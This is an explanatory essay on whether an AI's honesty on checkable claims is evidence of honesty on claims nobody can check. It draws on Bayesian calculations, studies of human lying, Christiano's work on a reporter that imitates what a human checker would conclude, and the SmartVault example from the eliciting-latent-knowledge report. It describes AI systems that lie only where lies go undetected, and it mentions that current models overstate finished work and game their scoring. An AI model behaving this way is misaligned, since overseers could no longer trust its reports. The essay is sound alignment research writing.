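# Honesty on verifiable claims as weak evidence of honesty on unverifiable ones

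## What a check on single statements can score

Honesty on verifiable claims is the habit of telling the truth where someone can check. Developers, regulators and users mostly judge an AI system's honesty by comparing its individual statements with the facts, which works only for statements whose truth they can establish. A system that told the truth only where a lie would be detected could therefore earn a perfect record. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have tried to work out how much can be inferred from such a record about the statements nobody can check.

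### A verdict that tests can confirm and one that they cannot

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ask language models whether short Python functions are correct. Half of the functions are correct, and half have one small change that breaks them. For example, one function should return the n-th term of an arithmetic progression that starts at a and rises by d, which is a + (n − 1)d, but the altered copy computes a + (n − 2)d. A model that answers "buggy" must also name an input on which the function fails, such as `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, for which the correct function returns 9 and the altered one returns 7. Anyone can check this by running both functions.

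When a model answers "correct", it gives no input to run as a test. The altered function passes every test in which d is 0, since both formulas then return a, so a tester who tried only such inputs would wrongly conclude that the function is correct. A small code-specialised model in the study gave "correct" as its most probable answer for this function, although three of the eight answers the researchers sampled from it named a valid failing input.

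Dijkstra described the same asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none. His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, a complete test would take more than 10,000 years. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception for functions with few enough inputs, which a tester can prove correct by trying them all. Dijkstra's own solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For the arithmetic progression, a reader of the code can do this in a few seconds by comparing the formula with the definition.

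A *checker* scores statements and can be a person, a team, a program or another model. A claim is *verifiable* if a given checker has the time, tools and knowledge to establish whether it is true. A *statement-level check* tests honesty by scoring single statements, not the disposition behind them.

Most automatic tests of factual accuracy in long answers check individual statements. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes the leading methods as variations on one procedure, which splits an answer into verifiable units, retrieves outside evidence for each and combines the judgements. Methods differ in how they treat the rest of the answer. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) discards advice, fiction and opinion before scoring, and *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) makes this a standard by requiring the extracted claims to cover all the verifiable information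 in a text and leave out the unverifiable. This is reasonable, since a metric that treated a figure of speech as a failed fact would penalise good writing, but it also means that nothing in the discarded part can lower the score.

Three people checked 320 of the claims that Song and colleagues kept against up to ten Google search results each. They found support for 55% and a contradiction for 2.8%, and could not settle the remaining 42%. The metric puts contradicted and unsettled claims in a single "unsupported" class, so a false claim and an obscure true one lower a model's score equally. Bottman and Oblomkov chose the opposite rule for their training reward, which rewards "correct" without checking it and can teach a model to bluff. A checker may drop the claims it cannot verify, penalize them or reward them, but none of these rules scores a true claim higher than a false one.

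### What is true and what the system believes

A system is *truthful* if it says what is true and *honest* if it says what it believes to be true. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write both as conditions on every statement S: for a truthful system, stating S implies that S is true, and for an honest one, stating S implies that the system believes S. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give honesty a form that allows for uncertainty. If Y is the thing in question and Pr_A stands for the system's own probabilities, then the answer y is honest exactly when

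Pr_A(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every other possible answer y′. An honest answer, in other words, is the system's best guess.

A checker who knows the facts can measure whether a statement is true, but a true statement isn't always honest, and a false one isn't always a lie. A system can honestly state a false belief. It can also lie by saying something true that it believes is false. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, counts such statements as lies. To judge honesty, the checker must also assume that the system knew the answer. Otherwise, a false statement could be either a lie or a mistake.

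Sometimes the assumption is harmless. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if a system is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding truth then rewards honesty. But current models often don't meet that condition. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports an experiment on hard exam questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of real belief. They then trained the model to say, after each answer, whether that answer had been true. This training otherwise made the model more honest in new cases, but that effect mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts and contradicted the model's belief. Much of it came back when the admissions matched the false belief instead. So on questions that a model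 gets wrong, a checker who insists on the truth may be training the model to deny what it believes.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead tried to measure honesty directly in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They then gave the model a reason to say something else, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and counted a lie whenever its statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so evidence that a model knows more is not evidence that it lies less.

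But this method assumes that the neutral answer reveals the model's belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers can always tell what a model believes. They use a MASK item to ask whether a model that goes along with such a prompt is lying or only playing a part. They also show that some prompts seem to change what the model believes, in which case two contradictory answers could both be sincere. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and excluded prompts that claim new evidence. They also excluded contested questions, so every item concerns a verifiable fact. Researchers could run the same test on claims that nobody can verify, since comparing a statement with a belief does not strictly require a known fact. But a model that answered the neutral question insincerely would then pass, and researchers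 would have no accuracy score with which to detect this.

Given these difficulties, Evans and colleagues recommend that standards for AI systems require truth rather than honesty, partly because a system could satisfy a strict honesty rule by coming to believe convenient falsehoods. A truth standard avoids the puzzle about belief and bases enforcement on what evaluators can find out.

### Verifiable by whom, at what cost and by when

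Whether a claim is verifiable depends on who is checking it and when. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could confirm it by observation until Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues use this example to show that a fact can be hidden from some parties but not others, or hidden only for a time. Sharing the data does not always make a claim verifiable. In another of their examples, a drone streams its laser range measurements to a human operator, who receives every point but cannot interpret them as objects with shapes and distances.

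Differences between checkers matter more when a system talks to each person separately. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system could lie to the people who know least about a topic while telling the truth to those who know more. The falsehoods would then never reach anyone able to expose them. A doctor's ability to catch an error therefore does little to help a patient, unless the doctor sees the conversation or the system cannot tell doctors from patients.

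In the 2021 post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sorts questions into four tiers by how hard they are for people. The tiers appear below with examples from programming.

| Tier | Example | Can checkers train for accurate answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can answer quickly | Does `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)` return 9? | Yes |
| Humans can answer with careful thought | Does a page-long sorting routine keep equal entries in their original order? | Yes |
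| Careful humans make mistakes, but a thorough analysis catches them | Does a multiplier give the right product for every pair of 27-bit integers? | Yes, at the price of a proof |
| Humans never get the right answer | Is a program safe if its flaws are too subtle for any engineer to find? | No |

Christiano notes that people can at least train a system to give *plausible* answers in all four tiers. Someone who cannot judge the tone of a French sentence can still reject a reply that merely translates a word when the question was whether the author is angry or sad. This rules out nonsense, leaving a system that either tells the truth or, in his phrase, has "learned how to bullshit effectively". He also stresses that there are only a few tiers. Machine learning tends to generalise well from thousands of similar cases, but here a system has to generalise across a handful of large jumps, and nobody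 can mark its answers after the last one.

The tiers sort questions by difficulty, but claims can go unchecked for other reasons too, and the reasons affect how much a liar risks. Some claims are too expensive to check them all, but a checker with the money can spot-check a few, so each carries some risk of exposure. Others, such as a forecast of next year's harvest, can't be settled yet. A system that expects its forecasts to be scored later has a reason to be careful now. A claim that no expert can evaluate carries neither risk. Evans and colleagues compare people facing very capable systems to a hunter-gatherer asked to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

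Other claims are about the system itself, such as what it believes or why it gave an answer. Friedl and colleagues observe that if people cannot interpret a system's workings, its beliefs may be hidden even from its developers. Better telescopes and longer waits don't help check these claims, because the evidence lies inside the system. "I believe this" is such a claim, so every test of honesty has to rely on some assumption about belief.

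### The argument from a clean record

*Selective honesty* is honesty only on claims that a checker can verify. It may be deliberate or a by-product of training. The steps below give the case for suspecting it despite a clean record, along with the question each step raises.

1. A statement-level check scores only verifiable claims for their truth. (Can better methods bring more claims within the checker's reach, and can the system tell which claims are within it already?)
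2. At least two policies score equally well on those claims. One reports what the system believes on every question. The other does so only where the checker would notice a falsehood, for instance by always reporting what the checker would conclude. (How do the two policies work, and does training ever reward the second one more?)
3. Nothing else favours the honest policy strongly enough to make it much the likelier result. (Do systems that learn honesty on checkable questions carry it over to the others?)
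4. A clean record on verifiable claims is therefore weak evidence of honesty on the rest. (How weak, and what would make it stronger?)

Alignment researchers often call a reporter a direct translator if it passes on the system's own beliefs, and a human simulator if it predicts what the human would conclude. Friedl and colleagues again use code to illustrate the difference. Engineers train a system to label programs as correct or incorrect, and every label they supply is right. The system may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the engineers would say. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different labels to programs with flaws that the engineers would miss.

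The same paper derives an impossibility theorem from this. If the checker makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training, then the method may produce the system that imitates the checker. If the checker makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that is fully capable as measured by the checker's reward will imitate the checker.

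The theorem about the faultless checker proves that an outcome is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is. It also assumes the third premise, because a training method that is indifferent among optimal systems by definition doesn't favour the honest one. Real training methods are probably not indifferent. Neural networks may learn some policies more easily than others, and Christiano thinks it "kind of plausible" that a system that already has to tell the truth in most places would find it easiest to learn to tell the truth everywhere. Someone who shares that hope can accept the theorem and still reject the argument.

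## How far a clean record on checked claims should raise trust

Someone who shares Christiano's hope and someone who doesn't can reason correctly from the same clean record and end up with different degrees of trust. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how. It multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability, called its prior, by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

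### Fifty checks without a lie

Suppose a checker has three hypotheses about a system, with priors chosen only for illustration. With probability 0.5, the system is always honest. With probability 0.3, it is a careless liar that lies on 10% of its claims, whether or not anyone can check them. With probability 0.2, it is selectively honest and never lies where the checker would notice. Suppose also that the checker makes no mistakes and the system knows the answers, so every false statement is a lie. The checker verifies 50 claims and finds no lies.

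An honest system always produces such a record, and so does a selectively honest one. A careless liar produces it with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Bayes' rule then gives

P(honest throughout | 50 clean checks) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9^50 + 0.2) ≈ 0.713

The same calculation for shorter and longer records gives these probabilities:

| Clean checks | Honest throughout | Careless liar | Selectively honest |
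|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 62.1% | 13.0% | 24.9% |
| 20 | 67.9% | 5.0% | 27.2% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 0.2% | 28.5% |
| 100 | 71.4% | under 0.01% | 28.6% |

A clean record is evidence only against the careless liar, which would probably have failed a check. As the careless liar becomes less likely, its 30% probability moves to "honest throughout" and "selectively honest" in the ratio of their priors, 5 to 2. The probability that the system is honest throughout therefore can't exceed 0.5/0.7, or 5/7, however many checks it passes. In general, this ceiling is the prior of "honest throughout" divided by the sum of the priors of "honest throughout" and "selectively honest". The first 20 checks raise trust by 18 percentage points, while checks 51 to 100 raise it by about a tenth of a point.

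A longer clean record helps rule out systems that lie rarely. A system that lies on 1% of its claims passes 50 checks about 60% of the time, and it would take about 525 clean checks to make its record as improbable as the careless liar's is after 50. A longer record does not help detect a selectively honest system, which lies only on claims that can't be checked.

The clean record also raises the probability of selective honesty, from 20% to 28.5%. If a selectively honest system lies on half of the claims that nobody can check, the expected share of lies among those claims is 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 13% before any checking and 14.3% after 50 clean checks. The share rises because the record nearly rules out the system that lies on 10% of claims but shifts some of its probability to the selectively honest one. With these priors, a clean record lowers the expected share of lies among uncheckable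 claims only if the selectively honest system would lie on fewer than 35% of them.

A caught lie is much more informative than a pass. Under the idealised assumptions, one caught lie proves that the system is a careless liar, since neither of the other types ever lies on a checkable claim. Real checkers make mistakes. If this one wrongly marks 1% of true statements as lies, a pass favours "honest throughout" over "careless liar" by a factor of 1.11, while a reported lie favours "careless liar" by a factor of 10.9. It therefore takes about 23 passes to offset one reported lie.

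A checker can change the ratio of five to two only with evidence that honest and selectively honest systems would produce at different rates. One source would be claims that the checker can verify but the system believes can't be checked. If a selectively honest system lies on half of these, each true answer halves the odds that the system is selectively honest rather than honest throughout. After the 50 ordinary checks, three such answers would raise the probability of "honest throughout" from 71% to 95%, which no number of ordinary checks could do. The calculation only works if the system is wrong about which claims can be checked.

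### Checked claims are not a random sample

Evaluators often use a clean record to estimate how rarely a system lies. If a system lied on 5.8% of its claims, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one lie 95% of the time, so a checker who finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. This reasoning is sound for a random sample, in which every claim has the same chance of selection, but checkers pick claims they can verify, usually the easiest ones to verify.

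If v is the share of claims that the checker can verify, then

overall lie rate = v × (lie rate on verifiable claims) + (1 − v) × (lie rate on the rest)

A perfect record brings the first term close to zero, but the second can still be anything from 0 to 1 − v. For example, Song and colleagues' annotators could not settle 42% of the claims they checked, so even if every verdict was right, the share of false claims could be anywhere from 2.8%, the share they contradicted, to about 45%. Leaving out the unsettled claims gives an error rate of 4.8%, but this assumes they are false about as often as the settled ones.

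There are several reasons to doubt that unchecked claims resemble checked ones. Obscure subjects are harder both to look up and to know about, so even an honest system would probably make more mistakes on them. Feedback from users and developers corrects the errors they can see but may miss the rest. And if a system lies only in claims that won't be checked, the two groups differ, so assuming they are alike rules out this kind of dishonesty in advance.

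Random auditing solves part of the problem. A checker can draw claims at random from everything it could verify with enough effort, including the claims that are hard to check, and settle each one. The measured rate then holds for that whole group. The checker can also record forecasts now and score a random selection of them once the outcomes are known. But random sampling doesn't help with claims that the checker has no way to settle.

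### Whether people are honest in general

Checking gives a system a reason to be honest selectively, because lies are penalized only on claims that are checked. Selective honesty is therefore less arbitrary than a contrived hypothesis, such as a system that lies only on certain dates, which would also fit a clean record but which nobody treats as grounds for withholding trust. The incentive is enough to take selective honesty seriously, but neither it nor the argument so far explains the ratio of five to two.

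In ordinary speech, an honest person is honest in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers, and says few would credit her with the virtue of honesty. Whether many people are honest in this general sense is an empirical question, and psychologists have tried to find such a trait.

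In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied cheating, lying and stealing in about 11,000 schoolchildren, work described in Hartshorne, May and colleagues' *Studies in Deceit* (1928). In one kind of test, the researchers secretly copied the pupils' answer papers, then returned the originals with a key so that the pupils could mark their own work. Pupils who changed an answer thought that nobody could tell, but the researchers could check the paper against the copy. Other tests used party games, athletic contests and work done at home.

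In Hartshorne and May's tests of children, honesty on one test predicted honesty on another only weakly, with correlations that averaged a little over 0.2. If 70% of children are honest in each of two situations, and honesty in each is treated as a yes-or-no fact, a correlation of 0.2 means that 76% of those who are honest in one are also honest in the other (70% + 0.2 × 30%). Learning that a child was honest once therefore raises the estimated chance of honesty in the other situation by only six percentage points. Hartshorne and May concluded that children acquire specific habits in specific situations more than a general trait of honesty.

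Later psychologists who reanalysed the data objected that a single test is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single sum is a poor measure of a pupil's arithmetic. Averaging over many tests removes much of the noise. If any two tests correlate at r, then the average of k tests correlates with the average of k others at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single tests correlate at r = 0.2, combined scores from two sets of ten tests correlate at 0.71. Combined scores predict each other quite well, and the reanalyses found a modest general tendency beneath the specific habits. Behaviour on any one new test remains hard to predict, because even a combined score from an unlimited number of earlier tests would correlate with it at no more than √0.2, or about 0.45.

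The averaging works because the tests covered different situations, so it doesn't show that a longer record of the same kind of check would work as well. A thousand verified dates and place names would precisely measure only how a system behaves when asked about dates and place names.

More recent studies have found more consistency, at least between similar situations. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) measured dishonesty three times in 1,916 people, with up to three years between measurements. The tasks varied, and the reward was sometimes money and sometimes a way out of tedious work, but participants could always profit from a lie without incriminating themselves. In most cases, people who had lied before were likely to lie again. Personality questionnaires help predict who lies. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies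 of cheating to measure its link with a trait psychologists call Honesty-Humility, which earlier research had associated with less cheating.

In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Isabel Thielmann explains that earlier researchers found little consistency in honesty because they compared very different situations. She also warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another. In all three of her tasks, nobody could trace a lie to the person who told it, so the study shows that behaviour on some uncheckable reports predicts behaviour on others. Using a clean record on checkable claims to judge uncheckable ones means generalising across a bigger difference than any between her tasks.

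### Reports that nobody can check

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experimental studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries, to test economists' long-standing assumption that people lie whenever lying pays and nobody can catch them. If that were true, people would be honest only in reports that can be checked, and the prior for selective honesty in people would be close to 1. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and is paid in proportion to it. The experimenter can't tell whether any single report is true, but a fair die lands on six about a sixth of the time, so if a third of a large group report a six, some of them must be lying.

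To compare experiments with different payoffs, Abeler and colleagues put every report on a scale where −1 is the worst-paid report, 0 is what honest reporting would earn on average and +1 is the best-paid report. The average would be 1 if everybody lied for as much money as possible, but it was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The amounts at stake ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the average by no more than about 0.005. Reporting repeatedly didn't raise the average either. Some participants evidently lied by less than the maximum, since in almost all the experiments with a six-sided die, more than a sixth of reports were of the second-highest number.

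These numbers measure how much money people could have claimed but didn't, and can't be converted directly into a share of liars. They refute the assumption that people are honest only where someone can check, but new experiments in the same paper found that checking still makes a difference. In one, 155 students drew a numbered chip from an envelope in private and reported the number to an experimenter, who paid them that many pounds. Another 133 drew their number on a computer that recorded it, then took their own payment from an envelope of coins and left without meeting the experimenter, who could compare draws with payments but couldn't link either to a name. The students whose draws nobody could see claimed considerably more. Abeler and colleagues conclude that evidence from settings where researchers can observe the truth would be misleading about settings where they can't, which is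 the same sampling problem that arises with AI systems.

Another pair of experiments tested whether people lie more when a lie looks plausible. Participants drew a chip worth either £4 or £10. When one chip in ten was worth £10, about 39% of those who should have drawn £4 claimed the higher sum. When six in ten were worth £10, about 67% did. Both figures assume that nobody who drew £10 claimed £4. An inner reluctance to lie would not by itself explain the difference. Abeler and colleagues think people also care about seeming honest, and a claim of £10 looks less suspicious when many people really did draw £10.

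They combine the two motives in a simple formula for what a participant gets out of reporting r:

r − c × (1 if the report is a lie, otherwise 0) − θ × Λ(r)

Here c is how much the participant minds lying itself, Λ(r) is the share of liars among everyone who reports r, and θ is how much the participant minds being suspected of lying. For a die that pays 1 to 6, setting c = 3 and letting θ vary evenly between 0 and 12 closely matches the pooled results. In this model, about 27% of people report a six, and about 37% of those people are lying. Removing either motive makes the model fit worse.

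Judging from the formula, the three hypotheses seem too simple to describe people. Someone with a large c and no concern for appearances would always be honest, and someone with no c would be restrained only by how a report looks. The data fit a population in which most people have some c and some concern for appearances, so a person can be honest about small uncheckable things and lie when the sum is larger or a lie would look less suspicious.

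Psychology doesn't provide a number for how much a clean record on checked claims should raise trust. *The science of honesty* (2025), a review by Shalvi, Levine and colleagues, mainly criticizes the evidence for coming mostly from people who act alone and whose lies nobody can detect. Researchers know much less about settings where lying can lead to punishment, or where people lie together. In the collaboration studies that the review describes, about a fifth of 2,716 participants lied as much as they could. Evaluations of AI systems have the opposite gap, since they mostly cover claims that someone can check. A checker needs a study that follows the same individuals from settings where lies can be detected to settings where they can't. The comparison between visible and invisible draws comes close, but it used different students for each, so it can't show whether the students who were honest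 under observation would also have been honest without it.

### From people to trained models

Human base rates may be some evidence about language models, because models learn from human writing, in which people who lie about one thing often lie about others, and they may pick up the connection. But models acquire their dispositions very differently from people. Abeler and colleagues suggest that education or a professional code may be what makes people reluctant to lie. A developer trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it until the scores improve, so the checks later used to measure the model's honesty may have helped to shape it.

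Training on the checks changes the calculation. In the example with 50 checks, the checker only observes. If a developer instead retrains every careless liar until it passes, the probability that a model with a clean record is honest throughout depends on what the careless liars, 30% of the models, become. It is 80% if they all become honest and 50% if they all learn to avoid only the lies that the checker can catch. The record is clean in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. If the developer discards failing models and never trains on the checks, the probability is again at most 5/7.

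A wrong guess also has different consequences for people and for models. If the odds are five to two that someone with a clean record is honest in general, an employer who hires 700 such people can expect about 200 of them to be selectively honest, and their colleagues may catch some of them. At the same odds, a developer who releases one model to millions of users takes a 2/7 chance that every copy is selectively honest. Base rates from earlier models may also be too optimistic for later ones, since Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest.

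Some alignment researchers question whether honesty in models is a trait at all. Current models oversell their work, say tasks are finished when they aren't, and exploit flaws in how their work is scored. A person who did all this would probably also try to hide it, but models tend to admit it when a user confronts them and then do it again. Researchers who trained models on false answers also found that other kinds of dishonesty barely increased. On this view, a model's dishonest acts are separate habits that look alike to people.

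If that is right, there is less reason to worry that a model is being selectively honest because it has a general aim to deceive and is waiting for an opportunity. A lie about finished work would also be weaker evidence that the model lies about other things. But honesty in one area would then be equally weak evidence of honesty in another, so a clean record on checked claims would offer little reassurance about the rest. With the formula used for the schoolchildren, a correlation of zero leaves the estimate at 70% however well the model does on the checked claims.

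Selective honesty doesn't require a deceptive disposition either. A model can be a human simulator without aiming to deceive, so showing that models lack that disposition would not make human simulators less likely.

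## Reporting the truth or reporting what the checker would conclude

A system can become a human simulator through ordinary training, without anyone intending it. Paul Christiano described how in a series of 2021 posts. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines training an AI system to make money for him and to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 to his account. He picks questions that people can answer reliably and trains the system to give the same answers. If the system buys a share because it expects a merger, he wants it to tell him about the merger and the talks between executives that led it to expect one.

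Christiano hopes for a system that follows the *intended policy*, which is to state in ordinary language what it has worked out. A system that follows the *instrumental policy* gives good answers only because they earn good scores in training. It may do this by predicting what a person would answer, which works on the training questions but fails wherever the person would be wrong. Christiano often has in mind a system that aims only for good scores, with no plan to gain influence, though the name may suggest scheming.

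By his account, many machine learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected capable models to learn the intended policy, while many alignment researchers doubted that the project could work at all. He decided to look for the simplest case in which the intended policy would be hard to get.

### Which policy is shorter to describe

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano imagines a model that watches several days of video and then answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. People write the training answers. Suppose the model works out that someone will blackmail Alice, but those people would never notice. If asked, a model following the intended policy would reveal the blackmail, while one following the instrumental policy would say that nobody is blackmailing her, because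 that is what the people would write.

One of his two reasons for expecting the instrumental policy is that it may be much simpler. Both policies need the same model of the world, which he supposes for illustration takes a trillion bits to describe. A model good enough to predict Alice can also predict the people who write the answers, so the instrumental policy only has to point to the part of the model that represents those answers, which might take another 1,000 bits. The intended policy needs rules for translating the model's internal states into natural language, which might take 10,000 bits. If training favours short descriptions, so that each extra bit halves a policy's starting probability, the instrumental policy starts out 2^9,000 times more likely than the intended one.

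Christiano proposed a way to make up the difference. The developer trains one model to produce both an honest answer and a prediction of the human answer, and requires the two to agree on questions that people get right. The rules of translation then also help the model describe people. Very few possible descriptions of people have them using words correctly, so a model that already contains the correct use of words needs fewer bits to describe people who follow it. If this shortens the description by 10,000 bits, the total is a trillion plus 1,000, the same as for the instrumental policy alone.

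This would only put honest answering on an equal footing with predicting human answers. To favor honesty, he suggested adding some questions that people get wrong at first, with answers from a slower and more careful procedure. He called the assumptions behind the full scheme "somewhat-heroic". In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a researcher who worked on the idea with him found numerous problems with it and ways to patch some of them.

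### A vault with a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, gives a longer treatment with a simpler example. It describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has a camera and so many moving parts that no person could operate them all, so an AI system does it. One component, the *predictor*, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

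Some of those actions stop thieves, but others let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. This is *latent knowledge*, meaning something the system has worked out about the world that its checker, here the people watching the footage, cannot observe.

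The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can't train it on scenes that would fool them, because they would supply wrong answers. Instead, they train it on scenes where the vault is operated by a weaker AI system whose plans they can follow completely and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully about the scenes that would fool them.

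At least two reporters would pass this training. The table shows their answers to the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief covers the camera with a crooked photograph and takes the diamond | A crooked photograph | No | No | Yes |
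| The thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

Christiano and colleagues work out the difference for a case where both the predictor and the people reason with *Bayes nets*, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and picks the matching value. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone.

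Christiano had written the two as formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*. In simplified form, if q is the question and ω is everything the person can see, the answers are

direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | ω))

P is the person's probability distribution over states of the world s, and P′ is the system's distribution over states s′ described in its own terms. The function c translates the system's states into the person's, and Answer turns a person's picture of the world into words. When ω shows an intact diamond but a thief has left a fake, the person assigns nearly all the probability to "the diamond is there", while the system may assign nearly all of it to the theft. Only the direct translator uses P′ to decide what is true, and only it needs c.

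If the reporter is a human simulator, it does not protect the developers. When they search for plans that the reporter approves, a plan that fools people will pass, just as it would in a search for good-looking footage.

### Why the truth might be easier to learn

The best reason to expect a direct translator is that the predictor has already worked out what happened. A direct translator only has to look up how the predictor represents the diamond, while a human simulator needs a model of how people understand the world and has to run their reasoning from the beginning for every question. The programming example used by Friedl and colleagues has the same structure. A system that has found an input on which a program fails already has its answer, but to imitate the engineers it must also work out whether they would notice the failure.

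Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that translation would be the most natural thing for a reporter to learn, so a mild preference for simple or fast reporters might be enough to get an honest one. The argument is weaker if the predictor already contains a detailed model of people, as in Christiano's example about Alice, because the simulator could reuse that model just as the translator reuses the model of the diamond. But the vault's predictor might contain little information about people, and then the simulator would have to model them from scratch.

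The size of this advantage depends on how closely the system's concepts match human ones. Christiano and colleagues write that researchers who look inside a large language model recognise some of its computations and fail to recognise many others. They think such models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to locate, or may do some of their reasoning in ways that have no short explanation in human terms. Translation would be easy in the first case and long in the second.

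### Mistakes in the labels

Christiano also expected the instrumental policy because people make labeling errors. When a person labels a scene wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the error and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator gives the true answer and loses points. With enough such errors, training selects the simulator even if the translator is simpler.

Suppose the translator's description is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, and each label the translator fails to match adds the equivalent of 10 bits to its total. After 100 such labels, its advantage is gone. If one label in a thousand has a predictable error, this happens at about 100,000 labels, and the simulator's lead grows as more are added. The developer can't solve the problem by collecting more data of the same quality.

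Labelling errors favour the simulator over the translator only if the simulator can predict them. If a tired labeller presses the wrong key at random, neither reporter can anticipate it, so both are penalised equally. But if people always miss a certain kind of tampering, the simulator can learn to match their labels, while the translator is penalised every time it reports the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could train a second model to point out ways a label might be wrong, and drop the question if this leaves the person unsure. They could also look for methods that need less data. If a reporter can learn honesty from 10,000 examples, and the error rate is well below one in 10,000, the training set will probably contain no errors.

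They thought these remedies were promising and focused on the case with perfect labels. In that case the two reporters score exactly the same in training, so which one the developers get depends on what the training process happens to favour.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues use *worst-case analysis*, which rejects a training method if they can describe one plausible case, even an unlikely one, in which it fails. In their game, a "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a predictor and a group of people for which the method would produce a bad reporter. To win, the breaker has to show that the system understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong and that it knows better. A predictor knows better if, for example, it expects footage showing a diamond because it expects a convincing fake.

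They chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on present systems could fail with little warning soon after systems surpass their checkers. The standard also saves time, since researchers can test many methods on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment.

Richer training data can rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer. Suppose the developers ask a trusted person to operate the vault and try to deceive another person who is watching, and the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator uses number 9, and the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator then labels the scene correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all 100 gets every such scene right,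 but it would still miss an attack that no person could think of, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an undiscovered effect in its transistors.

AI assistants could teach people about more kinds of attack, but the reporter might then learn to imitate the best-informed person the developers have the resources to produce. The predictor may gain knowledge in training with fewer resources than anyone would need to explain it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts how proteins fold might take far fewer resources to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

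Developers could instead change what training favours, for example by penalising complicated reporters. The breaker answers with an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. Creatures in this world can see only how many live cells there are in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have never seen a cell, but they know a kind of object that moves diagonally and have rules of thumb for how it behaves. A predictor that tracks every cell can locate these objects only by their exact patterns. The direct translator has to store those patterns, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. The human simulator stores the creatures' rules of thumb, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler, so the penalty favours it over the honest direct translator.

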